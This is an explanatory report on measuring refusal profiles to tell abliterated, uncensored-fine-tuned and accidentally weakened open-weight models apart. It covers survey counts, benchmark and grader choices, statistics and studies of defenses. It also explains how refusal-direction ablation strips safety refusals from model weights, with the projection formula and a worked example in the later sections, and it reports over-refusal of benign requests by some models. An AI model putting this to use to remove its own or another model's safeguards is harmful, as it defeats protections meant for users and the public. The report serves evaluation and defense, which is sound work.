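# Telling Abliterated, Uncensored and Accidentally Weakened Language Models Apart by How They Refuse

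## Refusals and the three ways a model loses them

Most large language models that companies offer to the public turn down certain requests. A user who asks for the recipe of a nerve agent, for example, gets a short reply, called a refusal, saying that the model cannot help. Developers train refusals into a model before they release it. If they release it for download, anyone can change it, and some changes remove or weaken the refusals, either on purpose or without anybody noticing. A person who then tries the changed model can see that it answers requests it should refuse, but not why.

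### Open weights, training and derivatives

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, typically billions of numbers that set how strongly the units of its network affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight if the public can download its weights. Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones because the developer usually withholds the training data and code, but users can still run them on their own computers and alter them.

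In pre-training, the developer trains the network on an enormous quantity of text. The resulting pretrained model can continue a text but not do much else. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web, and it hasn't been trained to refuse. The model learns to refuse in the next stage, post-training. The developer trains it on instructions paired with good replies, which is called instruction tuning, then usually rewards replies that people prefer and penalises ones they dislike. Some of the requests used in this training are harmful, and for these the good reply is a refusal.

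Companies that serve a model over the internet can also use filters to block bad requests before they reach the model or bad answers before they reach the user. Those filters aren't in the weights, so someone who downloads the model and runs it themselves gets only the protection that training left in the weights, and they can edit those weights.

Most open-weight development consists of editing existing models. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, held 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). A repository is a folder that usually holds one published model. Many of these models are derived from others. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derived model as one that starts from another model's weights and is then changed by further training, quantization or merging. Quantization stores the weights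 with less precision, so the file fits on a cheaper machine. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. The released model that is changed is called the parent model.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced these family trees across 1.86 million models. One of the smaller trees they draw is for IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes (models given further training) and thirteen were quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 4,386 uncensored variants of Meta's Llama alone, though that count covers a family of releases rather than a single parent.

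A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a hosting site can delete a repository, but people who have downloaded the weights keep them and can post them elsewhere.

### Three causes

Abliteration edits a model's weights without further training. As a model processes a request, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which differ between requests it refuses and requests it answers. Most of that difference lies along one direction, called the refusal direction, and abliteration changes the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations along it. Typically, a hobbyist downloads a newly released chat model, applies the edit and uploads the result under the original name with "abliterated" added.

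An uncensoring fine-tune is a model that has been trained further to make it comply with requests. The training examples may be ordinary conversations with every refusal deleted, or conversations that contain harmful answers. For example, a horror writer who is tired of a model stopping at violent scenes might train it on stories and role-play that never break off.

Accidental erosion happens when someone fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model for another purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals. For example, a clinic might train a model on its discharge letters to teach it the clinic's writing style, and the new model might then answer some requests that the original model refused. The clinic may never find out, because no one there makes such requests.

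Real models do not always fit a single category. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the trade in such models, describes one that Venice.ai commissioned from a well-known maker of uncensored models. The maker used both fine-tuning and orthogonalization, a form of the weight edit behind abliteration. Merging can remove refusals on purpose, when someone blends in an uncensored model for its lack of restraint, or by accident, when someone blends two ordinary models for better prose. A pretrained model that answers everything has not lost its refusals, because it never learned to refuse.

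Model names on download pages are a poor guide to how a model lost its refusals, and any test that treats them as the truth inherits their errors. Uploaders choose the names freely and use "abliterated" and "uncensored" loosely. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with "abliterated" in its name that is a three-stage merge of six models, two of them uncensored. "Uncensored" can mean an edit, a fine-tune, a merge or only that the uploader hopes the model won't refuse, and Sokhansanj warns that models sold under that word may still refuse some prompts. For 21% of the original uncensored models in its collection, 10a Labs found nothing in the repository's description or tags to show how the maker had removed the refusals.

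### Why the cause matters once the loss is known

If a test shows that a model answers harmful requests, some buyers are right to reject it without finding out why. But the cause matters for judging the publisher. Whoever made an abliterated model or an uncensoring fine-tune meant to remove refusals, while the clinic weakened them by accident and would probably be glad to hear about the problem.

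People who remove refusals on purpose also don't necessarily intend harm. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 applications on GitHub that integrate, recommend or default to uncensored models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. It called the rest ambiguous, meaning they could be used for legitimate or harmful ends. The account on a model's download page may not be the one that removed its refusals. Only 24% of the accounts that produce uncensored models also redistribute them, and uncensored models make up about 6% of the more than 26,000 models released by one of the three biggest redistributors. That account seems to convert models more or less indiscriminately, so intent has to be judged from the model it converted.

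How a model lost its refusals also affects what else may have changed. An edit aimed at one direction has a narrow purpose, though its effects are sometimes broader. Fine-tuning teaches a model whatever the examples contain. Lin and colleagues found 183 models fine-tuned on data stripped of refusals and moral content, and 454 fine-tuned on data that included harmful material. Both kinds might do equally badly on a test of refusals, but the second kind has also been trained to produce the harmful material. In the clinic's case, the same change weakened the model's refusals and produced the letters the clinic wanted.

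The remedy depends mostly on this last point. Someone who finds that a model is a plain abliterated copy can go back to the parent, which has the refusals and, to the extent that the edit was narrow, the same abilities. The clinic would lose its house style by doing that, so it makes more sense for it to retrain with some refusals among the examples, or to repeat the adaptation from the parent more carefully. An uncensoring fine-tune is harder to fix. Retraining might restore refusals, but it leaves in place whatever else the data taught, and the buyer often cannot inspect the data. Replacing the model therefore looks safer, unless it has a skill that no other model offers.

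### How many there are

Abliterated models are available on Hugging Face and GitHub, which anyone can search, and three recent surveys have searched Hugging Face. After a demonstration for members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, one congressman described the models as available on a kind of black market, but WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, noted that neither site is a black market.

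10a Labs searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything from 15 accounts it knew to be prolific. This produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and threw out 30.3% as false hits. No human checked a sample of the sorting, so its error rate is unknown.

Lin and colleagues started from 17,104 models, found through 15 search terms, the names of 41 mainstream models, a directory site and a set of applications. They built a graph of which model or dataset came from which, labelled some of the models by hand as censored or uncensored, and trained a classifier to extend those labels to other models through the graph's links. The idea is that a model is probably uncensored if its parent and training data both are, even if its page doesn't mention refusals.

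Sokhansanj found models using search terms and a filter for text-generating models, and kept doubtful cases. He ran only 20 of the models, and those 20 complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average.

| Survey | Data up to | Repositories counted | Compressed copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | 8,608 | more than half are in GGUF, a file format for home computers |
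| 10a Labs | early March 2026 | 12,360, including 178 datasets | 8,164 |

Even the highest figure is less than half of one per cent of the site. The last column shows that most of these repositories hold a repackaged copy of a model that someone had already altered. 10a Labs puts the number of original uncensored models at 3,471, with an average of 2.4 compressed copies each. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but copies by other people remain. Lin and colleagues found that a third of their models had also spread to five other platforms. So the file that a user downloads is quite likely two or more steps from the parent model, and the refusals were lost at some point along the way.

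The totals differ partly because the surveys cover different dates. An automated removal tool appeared in November 2025, after the two earlier surveys had closed. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

Most of the disagreement is about what to count. 10a Labs wanted models whose safety behaviour someone had intentionally modified. Lin and colleagues wanted models without adequate safeguards, whatever the reason, so they included GPT-J-6B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, although nobody had removed safeguards from either. Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model, tops their list with nearly 20 million downloads. Sokhansanj included "roleplay" among the search terms, and role-play models are not necessarily uncensored.

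The first and last rows of the table are closer together without the copies and merges. Lin and colleagues list 548 abliterated models and 1,620 that their makers had trained or fine-tuned, for a total of 2,168. The monthly rate from 10a Labs implies roughly 1,960 originals before the new tool arrived. The two periods start almost two years apart and the definitions differ, so the totals are less comparable than they look, but a couple of thousand deliberately altered originals by mid-2025 seems about right.

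None of the three surveys measures accidental erosion. 10a Labs excludes it by definition, and the other two could include it only by chance, since nobody tags a model as having lost its refusals by mistake. There is no good estimate of how common it is, but it could easily affect more models than the other two causes combined, given how many ordinary fine-tunes are on Hugging Face.

The surveys relied on names, tags and descriptions because running all the models was not feasible. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing each one takes at least ten minutes, and the site hosting them already held 700,000 language models by June 2024. Someone judging a single model may have a wrong description or none at all, but can easily send the model a few hundred requests and read the responses. Unsafe answers alone will not reveal the cause, since all three causes produce them. Other details of the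 responses might: how many refusals remain and on which subjects, whether the model attaches warnings to the answers it does give, and how it handles harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

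## How a refusal profile is measured

A refusal profile is a table with a row for each kind of request and a column for each of four responses: refusal, partial answer, answer with a disclaimer, and plain answer. Each cell gives the count for the parent and then the count for the model under test. In the invented example below, the clinic from the previous section sent the same 80 requests to the parent and the model it trained on discharge letters.

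| Kind of request (20 of each) | Refusal | Partial answer | Answer with disclaimer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 19 → 17 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Fraud | 17 → 9 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Illegal drugs | 12 → 3 | 3 → 2 | 4 → 6 | 1 → 9 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 3 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 3 | 14 → 16 |

The compliance rate on the 60 harmful requests, counting answers with and without a disclaimer, rose from 12% to 42%. Most of the lost refusals were for requests about drugs and fraud, while the model still refuses nearly every request about weapons.

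Testers have to state how they treat partial answers, because the choice can substantially change the reported refusal rate. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests about protein design. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of the replies. Adding partial answers and replies without usable content raised the figure to 47.3%.

### Choosing the requests

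The harmful requests should cover several kinds of harm, with enough of each to fill a row of the profile. Using published test sets saves the work of writing new ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) combines 972 harmful requests: 100 from JailbreakBench, 200 from XSTest, 313 from StrongREJECT, 159 from HarmBench and 200 requests for malicious code from Young's own collection.

Even among unaltered models, which one refuses more can depend on the mix of requests. Google's Gemma-4-31B had a refusal rate 5.7 percentage points lower than the older Gemma-2-27B's on the four public sets, but 27 points higher on the malicious-code requests.

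People who remove refusals from models can use public request sets too. Young found that 44 of the 972 requests, including 17 of the 100 from JailbreakBench, matched ones in the collection used to make the edits being studied. An edited model may refuse those requests less often than it refuses others, so it makes sense to report the results without them as well.

Harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, share words with harmful requests but are safe to answer. Testers use them to measure over-refusal. XSTest has 250 of them in ten categories, and JailbreakBench has 100 harmless requests to compare with its harmful ones.

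A tester needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones to distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that refuses nearly everything. Weidener and colleagues' benchmark has 47 groups of three requests. Within each group, the task stays the same while the target protein changes from an ordinary human one to one from a dangerous organism. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all requests and 91.5% of the benign ones, so it barely distinguished benign requests from the rest. Grok 4.20 refused only 46.3% overall, but it refused 81.7% of the most dangerous third and 3.0% of the benign third.

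### Generating the answers

Software that runs a chat model puts the user's message into a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where the message starts and where the reply should begin. The model learned to refuse by training on text in that pattern. If a tester omits the template or uses one from another model, the model may continue the text instead of replying to it, and the result is weak evidence of how it refuses.

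Gemma-2's template has no slot for a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's message. The templates of two recent Qwen models open a reasoning block before the answer, and Young switched this block off. Some templates insert a default system prompt if the user supplies none, so an uploader could change how a model refuses by editing the template without changing the weights.

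Weidener and colleagues tested how much the system prompt can affect refusals. Their main benchmark used a single neutral prompt, which told the model that it was a helpful research assistant in computational biology. In a side experiment, they gave 36 of the requests to five models and varied only the system prompt. They tried no system prompt, one that described the model as a senior researcher with professional judgment, one that vouched for the user as a credentialed scientist, and one that told the model to refuse when in doubt. They collected five replies for each combination, or 3,600 in total. The table gives the percentage refused.

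| Model | Neutral prompt | No prompt | Model as researcher | Credentialed user | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 80.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 |

Across the four alternative framings, the refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by 5.6 and 6.7 points, and those of the other three models by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Nearly all of the larger variation comes from the instruction to refuse when in doubt. Mistral Large 3 and Nova Pro hardly ever refused under the other framings, though DeepSeek R1 varied a little more.

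Most of the Claude models' refusals in this experiment came back from Anthropic's service as filtered content. Downloaded models run without that filter, so the Claude models' steadiness is less relevant to them than it looks. The other three models are probably a better guide, although 36 requests from one scientific field are limited evidence.

The main benchmark's often-quoted refusal rates range from 0.1% for one model to 94.6% for another. Every model had the same system prompt, so the spread reflects the models and their providers' filters.

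Temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is. At zero, the model always picks the likeliest word. If a model has a 45% chance of opening its reply with a refusal and a 55% chance of opening with an answer, it will answer every time at temperature zero but refuse in nearly half of the runs at temperature one.

Young took one reply per request at temperature zero and used the same settings for every model, citing work by Huang and colleagues that found refusals highly sensitive to these settings. Weidener and colleagues took five replies per request at temperature 0.7. Either method is defensible, but a tester comparing a parent model with its derivative should use the same one for both.

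The limit on reply length also matters, because a grader could easily mistake a cut-off reply for a partial answer. Young stopped replies after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 65.8% of the edited models' replies that were not refusals reached that limit. The tester should flag such replies or raise the limit.

### Sorting the answers into four classes

A harmless request, such as how to get into a locked garden shed without the key, can stand in for a harmful one to illustrate four kinds of response. A refusal gives no help. A partial answer might say that the hinges are the weak point but leave out how to remove them. An answer with a disclaimer gives the whole method and adds that readers should only do this to their own shed. A plain answer gives the whole method without a disclaimer.

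Published schemes classify replies slightly differently. In *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) separated bare refusals from refusals with advice, and had a class for replies that decline and then answer anyway. In the profile above, both kinds of refusal go in the first column, and a reply that declines and then gives the full answer goes with the disclaimers. Weidener and colleagues had a class for replies that deflect or answer a different question. These also belong with the refusals. They kept empty or off-topic replies separate, which makes sense for edited models because an edit can damage a model's ability to write. Such damage seems to be rare, though, since at most 0.6% of replies from any of Young's main models were degenerate.

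The extra classes can distinguish models that have similar refusal rates. On the most dangerous requests in the protein benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview directly refused 6.4% and Qwen3 Next 80B directly refused 6.8%. But Gemini answered 64.3% partially and 16.2% fully, while Qwen answered 16.2% partially and 72.8% fully.

### Graders and their mistakes

Reading several hundred replies from each of two models takes a person days, so testers mostly use automatic graders.

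Phrase matching is the method that takes the least effort. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "i cannot", "as an ai" and "illegal". A reply that begins "Sorry to hear you're locked out" and then explains how to remove the door's hinges would count as a refusal because it contains "sorry". The refusal "That's a job for a locksmith" would count as an answer because it contains none of the listed phrases.

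A trained classifier takes the whole reply as input. One example is WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI trained to label whether a reply is a refusal and whether it is harmful. It should label both of those examples correctly, but it might mislabel a reply with three paragraphs on trespass law and one sentence on the hinges. Its refusal label is also only yes or no, so it cannot fill four columns by itself.

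A general language model can grade replies by following written instructions. StrongREJECT supplies these instructions along with its requests. The grader marks whether the reply refuses and, if it doesn't, how specific and convincing it is, and these marks are combined into a score. A reply that is confident but wrong can still score well. For example, "Turn the small brass screw under the keyhole a quarter turn to the left and the bolt will drop" is specific and convincing, but most locks have no such screw. The tester also has to decide which scores correspond to which of the four classes.

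Young's 2026 study put phrase matching and WildGuard to work on the same replies. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies that both graders label the same way, and $p_e$ is the share expected to match if each grader assigned labels at random, using each label at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The fourth column of the table is calculated from Young's counts of disagreements.

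| Models | Refused, by phrase matching | Refused, by WildGuard | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 unedited parents | 82.8% | 80.2% | 91.7% | 0.73 |
| 42 models that Young edited | 39.9% | 31.5% | 71.7% | 0.39 |
| 8 abliterated models by other people | 22.9% | 6.4% | 78.6% | 0.18 |

The last kappa is low partly because refusals are so rare in those models that two graders would agree on 74% of replies by chance. But the disagreement still has a large effect on the measured refusal rate, which is almost a quarter of requests with one grader and about one in sixteen with the other.

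Much of the gap between phrase matching and WildGuard comes from safety phrases and disclaimers late in long answers. When phrase matching covered only the first 100 tokens, its average refusal rate for the 42 edited models was within half a point of WildGuard's. On individual models, the two rates still differed by an average of 7 points, with phrase matching higher for some models and lower for others.

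Phrase matching does well on unedited models. Weidener and colleagues checked it against a jury of three language models on 150 replies, and the two agreed on 97.3%. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase list missed. But phrase matching is unreliable on edited derivatives, which makes it a poor choice for a refusal profile, because the profile depends on comparing a derivative with its parent.

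WildGuard is probably more accurate than phrase matching, but it isn't a settled standard either. Young cites an earlier benchmark, SORRY-Bench, in which phrase matching reached a kappa of 0.37 with human labels, WildGuard 0.61, and language models fine-tuned for grading about 0.81. Nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on edited models. On Young's edited models it agreed well with a second trained grader, Qwen3Guard (kappa 0.82), but two similar graders may make the same mistakes.

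Language models can be unreliable graders. In Weidener and colleagues' framing experiment, one model on the jury labelled 58.1% of the replies it graded as having no usable content, though many of them were long technical answers. DeepSeek R1's measured refusal rate without a system prompt was 15.0% with such labels excluded, but would have been 93.3% if they had been counted as refusals.

Sorting replies into four classes is less reliable than sorting them into refusals and answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o sort replies into their four classes and compared 500 of its labels with those of three human experts. The labels matched for 96.4% of the replies, and for 99.6% when the labels were only safe or unsafe. The agreement is high, but the replies came from nine models from 2024 or earlier, none of them deliberately uncensored.

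A non-refusal is also not necessarily harmful. HarmBench includes a classifier that checks whether a reply carries out the harmful request. Of the replies from Young's larger edited models that WildGuard had not labelled as refusals, 75.1% did so according to this classifier. The rest might be evasive, wrong or useless.

It seems best to use two different graders and have people read a sample of the replies. Young suggests labelling by hand 100 replies on which the graders disagree and 50 on which they agree. The 100 would be enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within about six percentage points. Young's study had no such human check.

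### Sampling error

Even a perfect grader sees only the requests that the tester happened to choose. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ requests, the limits of the interval are

$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left(p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. Unlike the simpler textbook formula, it still works when the rate is close to 0 or 100%, which is where edited models often are.

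If a model answers 19 of 20 requests, its answer rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 99%. Answering 190 of 200 gives the same rate but narrows the interval to about 91% to 97%. A model that answers all 20 of 20 requests could still have a true refusal rate of one in six.

A category with 20 requests can reveal a collapse but not a modest difference. Suppose a model answers 19 of 20 requests about fraud and 15 of 20 about weapons. If the true rates were equal, a gap of at least those 20 points would still arise about 18% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The count for weapons would have to fall to 13 before that chance dropped below 5%. A profile with ten categories also has 45 pairs to compare, so a couple of them will probably look different by luck.

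Repeating a request adds less evidence than asking a new one. Weidener and colleagues put 15 especially dangerous requests to each model five times. Several models refused all 75 times, and the paper gives a confidence interval of 95.1% to 100% for their refusal rate. That interval treats the 75 replies as independent, but a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again. Counting each request only once drops the lower limit to about 80%. A tester with time for 100 replies per category learns more about the category from 100 different requests than from 20 requests asked five times each.

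Comparing a model with its parent is easier because both get the same requests. In the invented table, refusals about fraud fell from 17 to 9. A test that treats the two columns as unrelated samples gives about a 2% probability of a gap that large arising by chance. If the clinic's model refused nothing that the parent had answered, all eight changes were from refusing to answering. In that case McNemar's test, which uses only the requests on which the two models differ, gives a probability of 0.8%.

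### Why the parent needs the same test

A high compliance rate shows a loss of refusals only if the parent model refused. The ten unedited parents in Young's study refused between 55.7% (Mistral-Small-2409) and 89.9% (Qwen3.8-27B) of the same 972 requests. A derivative that refuses 56% of them has lost many refusals if it comes from Qwen3.8-27B, but apparently none if it comes from Mistral-Small-2409.

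Some parent models refuse almost nothing in a given field. The 15 dangerous requests mentioned above asked openly for harmful biological work, with no medical or defensive purpose, and Weidener and colleagues expected any well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of them. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused one of 75 attempts. Refusals were identified with a phrase list, which tends to miss hedged ones, so the true figures may be a little higher. Someone who saw only these results could easily mistake all three for uncensored models, though they are the versions their developers offer to the public.

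One way to account for the parent's own refusal rate is to measure the share of the requests it refused that the derivative still refuses, as Young did in one analysis. If the parent also refused every request that the clinic's model refused, that share is 9 of 17 for fraud and 3 of 12 for drugs. A category in which the parent refused one request in 20 provides little evidence about what happened to the derivative, because there were almost no refusals to remove.

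The tester has to run the parent model with the same template, system prompt, temperature, length limit and grader as the modified model. Most uncensored repositories hold compressed copies, so the parent should be compressed the same way where possible. Otherwise, some of the difference between the two models' results may come from the file format. If nobody knows which model the parent was, the tester can report how often the modified model complies, but not how much less it refuses than its parent.

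## What refusal-direction ablation does to refusals

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 openly released chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found that, in each one, a single direction in the activations largely governed whether the model refused. Abliteration grew out of this finding.

To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues compared a model's average activations on harmful requests with its average activations on harmless ones. The difference alone doesn't prove much, because harmful requests mention weapons and drugs more often and the direction might only track vocabulary. They therefore tested the effect of changing the activations. Removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. This is good evidence that the direction affects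 refusal and doesn't merely accompany it. They left open what the direction represents.

### The edit as geometry

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what the edit does. Suppose a model's activations average (7, 1) on harmful requests and (4, −3) on harmless ones. The difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the refusal direction $r$ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

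To find how much of an activation $a$ lies along $r$, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. For the harmful average this gives 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5. Ablation subtracts that part:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot r)\,r$$

The harmful average becomes (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3), which is the same as the harmless average. The harmless average does not change, because its component along $r$ is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. In real models, harmless requests usually have some component along $r$ too, and ablation removes it, which can cause side effects.

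A second harmful request, on a different subject, has the activation (7.8, 0.4). Its component along $r$ is also 5, and the edit moves it to (4.8, −3.6). The activations of the two harmful requests differ by (0.8, −0.6) both before and after the edit. The model can therefore still distinguish a question about poison from one about burglary, but it no longer has the signal that made it refuse both.

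### What this predicts for the profile

If a model's refusals of requests about nerve agents and forged invoices depend on the same direction, one edit should remove both. Refusals should then fall in every category, including those where the parent model refused most often. An abliterated copy of the clinic's parent model might refuse only one or two of the 20 requests in each category, whereas the clinic's own model still refused nearly every request about weapons.

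Ablation should also reduce over-refusal. A model that won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program presumably refuses because the wording shifts its activations along the refusal direction. Ablation prevents that shift whether or not the request is harmful.

Most other behaviour should stay the same, because the edit removes one dimension out of thousands. The edit also doesn't train the model on example replies that could teach it new facts or a new writing style, so an abliterated model should answer harmful questions in much the same voice that its parent uses for harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues found that scores on knowledge tests barely changed, although scores on a truthfulness test fell.

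If the single-direction account is literally true, ablation should also remove almost all refusals. This is the easiest prediction to check on a downloaded model, and the evidence for it is mixed. Even in the original study, the edited models' compliance rates varied widely by model and system prompt.

### Longer refusals and safer pre-training

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) asked three small chat models 550 harmful questions before and after abliteration. They also retrained each original model to give longer refusals, then abliterated the retrained version. The table gives the percentage of questions each model refused.

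| Parent | Unedited | Abliterated | Retrained | Retrained, then abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

The ordinary models' refusal rates fell by 78 to 80 percentage points, a large drop that still left them short of near-total compliance. The lowest remaining rate, 13.6%, corresponds to 75 refusals and has a 95% interval of about 11% to 17%, so sampling error doesn't explain the remaining refusals. The team tried many candidate directions for each model and reported the one that removed the most refusals while keeping the replies coherent, so a careless edit doesn't explain them either.

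The count of remaining refusals may be too high, though, because the study used a language model to sort replies into safe and unsafe, then counted every safe reply as a refusal. The count would therefore include vague answers that neither refused nor helped.

GPT-4o wrote refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts for the retraining. Each refusal first described the topic neutrally, then declined, then gave an ethical reason. The team mixed these with 5,711 ordinary instructions and replies. Abliteration lowered the retrained models' refusal rates by at most 9.1 points. The lowest refusal rate was 89.3% when graded by Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta used as a second grader.

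Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute this to the form of ordinary refusals. Most are short and nearly identical, so the model can produce them with one concentrated signal, which is easy to remove. A long refusal that discusses the topic and gives reasons would spread the signal over more dimensions. Their measurements fit this account. Abliteration shrank the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 38% in the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by only 13% in the retrained version.

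The retrained models probably resist this edit, but the reason is less certain. The study had no comparison model retrained on the same prompts with short refusals, so some of the resistance could come from the additional training rather than the length of the refusals. The result also depends on the choice of grader, because if the edit removed the refusal from a reply but left the neutral account of the topic, both graders might still have classified the reply as safe.

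Refusals can also survive ablation because of what a model reads in pre-training. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested six versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights. One was trained on unfiltered text, one on text filtered for safety, and four on filtered text plus harmful passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones. The training text for some of those four also included labels marking harmful content, example refusals, or both.

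Before the edit, the version with rewritten passages but no labels or example refusals refused more harmful requests than any other version, but it lost many of those refusals afterwards. Adding labels or example refusals reduced the loss, and the version with both lost the least. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that refusal training alone is easy to undo, but none of the six versions was trained that way.

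They also tested four ordinary chat models. Llama-3.3 lost the most refusals, GLM-4 lost some, and Qwen3 lost none. The method might explain the surprising Qwen3 result. The team subtracted each group's average before looking for the direction in which activations varied most. This removes the difference between the averages, which Arditi and colleagues used to define the refusal direction. The edit may therefore have removed something else, at least in Qwen3.

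The study is also small, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts per model and no error bars. A model that refuses 45 of 50 harmful prompts has a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%, so modest differences between versions could be due to chance. The grading was more careful. Two people labelled 200 replies and agreed on 195, and the labels from GPT-5, the main grader, closely matched theirs. But the team edited the activations while each model ran and didn't change the weights, so the results apply to downloaded abliterated models only by analogy.

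### Newer models and their predecessors

Young made a much larger comparison, editing each of ten parent models in four or five ways. The parents form five pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same family. One kind of edit removes one or more estimated directions. The other kind, labelled an optimised edit in the table, searches for a change to the weights that makes the model treat harmful requests more like harmless ones, without looking for a direction. People call both kinds abliteration, though they leave different traces in the weights.

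The table gives the percentage of the 972 harmful requests that WildGuard labelled as refused, with 95% intervals in parentheses. For the edits that remove directions, it shows the ones that left the fewest and the most refusals.

| Parent | Unedited | Direction edit, fewest left | Direction edit, most left | Optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 (74.1–79.4) | 3.9 (2.9–5.3) | 47.4 (44.3–50.6) | 6.1 (4.7–7.8) |
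| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 (87.9–91.7) | 14.0 (12.0–16.3) | 74.3 (71.4–76.9) | 40.4 (37.4–43.5) |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 (86.1–90.1) | 45.2 (42.1–48.3) | 73.8 (70.9–76.4) | 26.6 (24.0–29.5) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 (87.2–91.1) | 40.4 (37.4–43.5) | 90.1 (88.1–91.8) | 0.6 (0.3–1.3) |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 (80.8–85.4) | 3.6 (2.6–5.0) | 33.5 (30.6–36.6) | 13.3 (11.3–15.5) |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 (81.6–86.2) | 41.7 (38.6–44.8) | 68.3 (65.3–71.2) | 10.8 (9.0–12.9) |
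| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 (52.6–58.8) | 3.7 (2.7–5.1) | 32.8 (29.9–35.8) | 4.9 (3.7–6.5) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 (70.7–76.2) | 4.0 (2.9–5.4) | 28.5 (25.7–31.4) | 4.2 (3.1–5.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 (69.2–74.8) | 12.2 (10.3–14.5) | 52.6 (49.4–55.7) | 4.7 (3.6–6.3) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 (86.3–90.3) | 18.0 (15.7–20.5) | 73.8 (70.9–76.4) | 18.9 (16.6–21.5) |

Only 11 of the 42 edited models refused fewer than 10% of the requests, and 10 still refused more than half. Looking for near-total compliance to identify abliterated models would have missed most of the 42.

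Young tested a claim by the developer of the optimised edit that removing a direction works well on older models and increasingly fails on new ones. The OLMo pair fits the claim best. Its two parent models refused about equally often, but the direction edits left 36.9 points more refusal on the newer one (interval 22 to 52 points, allowing for variation between runs). The Mistral pair showed almost no difference, and the Qwen and Gemma pairs fell in between. With the optimised edit, the newer Qwen-27B kept 34 points more refusal than its predecessor, while the newer Gemma kept 26 points less. A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to how many refusals an edit will leave.

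The profile's other predictions were more accurate. Over-refusal on 350 harmless requests fell clearly in 41 of the 42 edited models. The exception was the Gemma-4-31B edit that failed altogether, since the model still refused 90.1% of harmful requests. Many of the edited models refused none of the 200 requests for malicious code, although their parent models had refused many of them.

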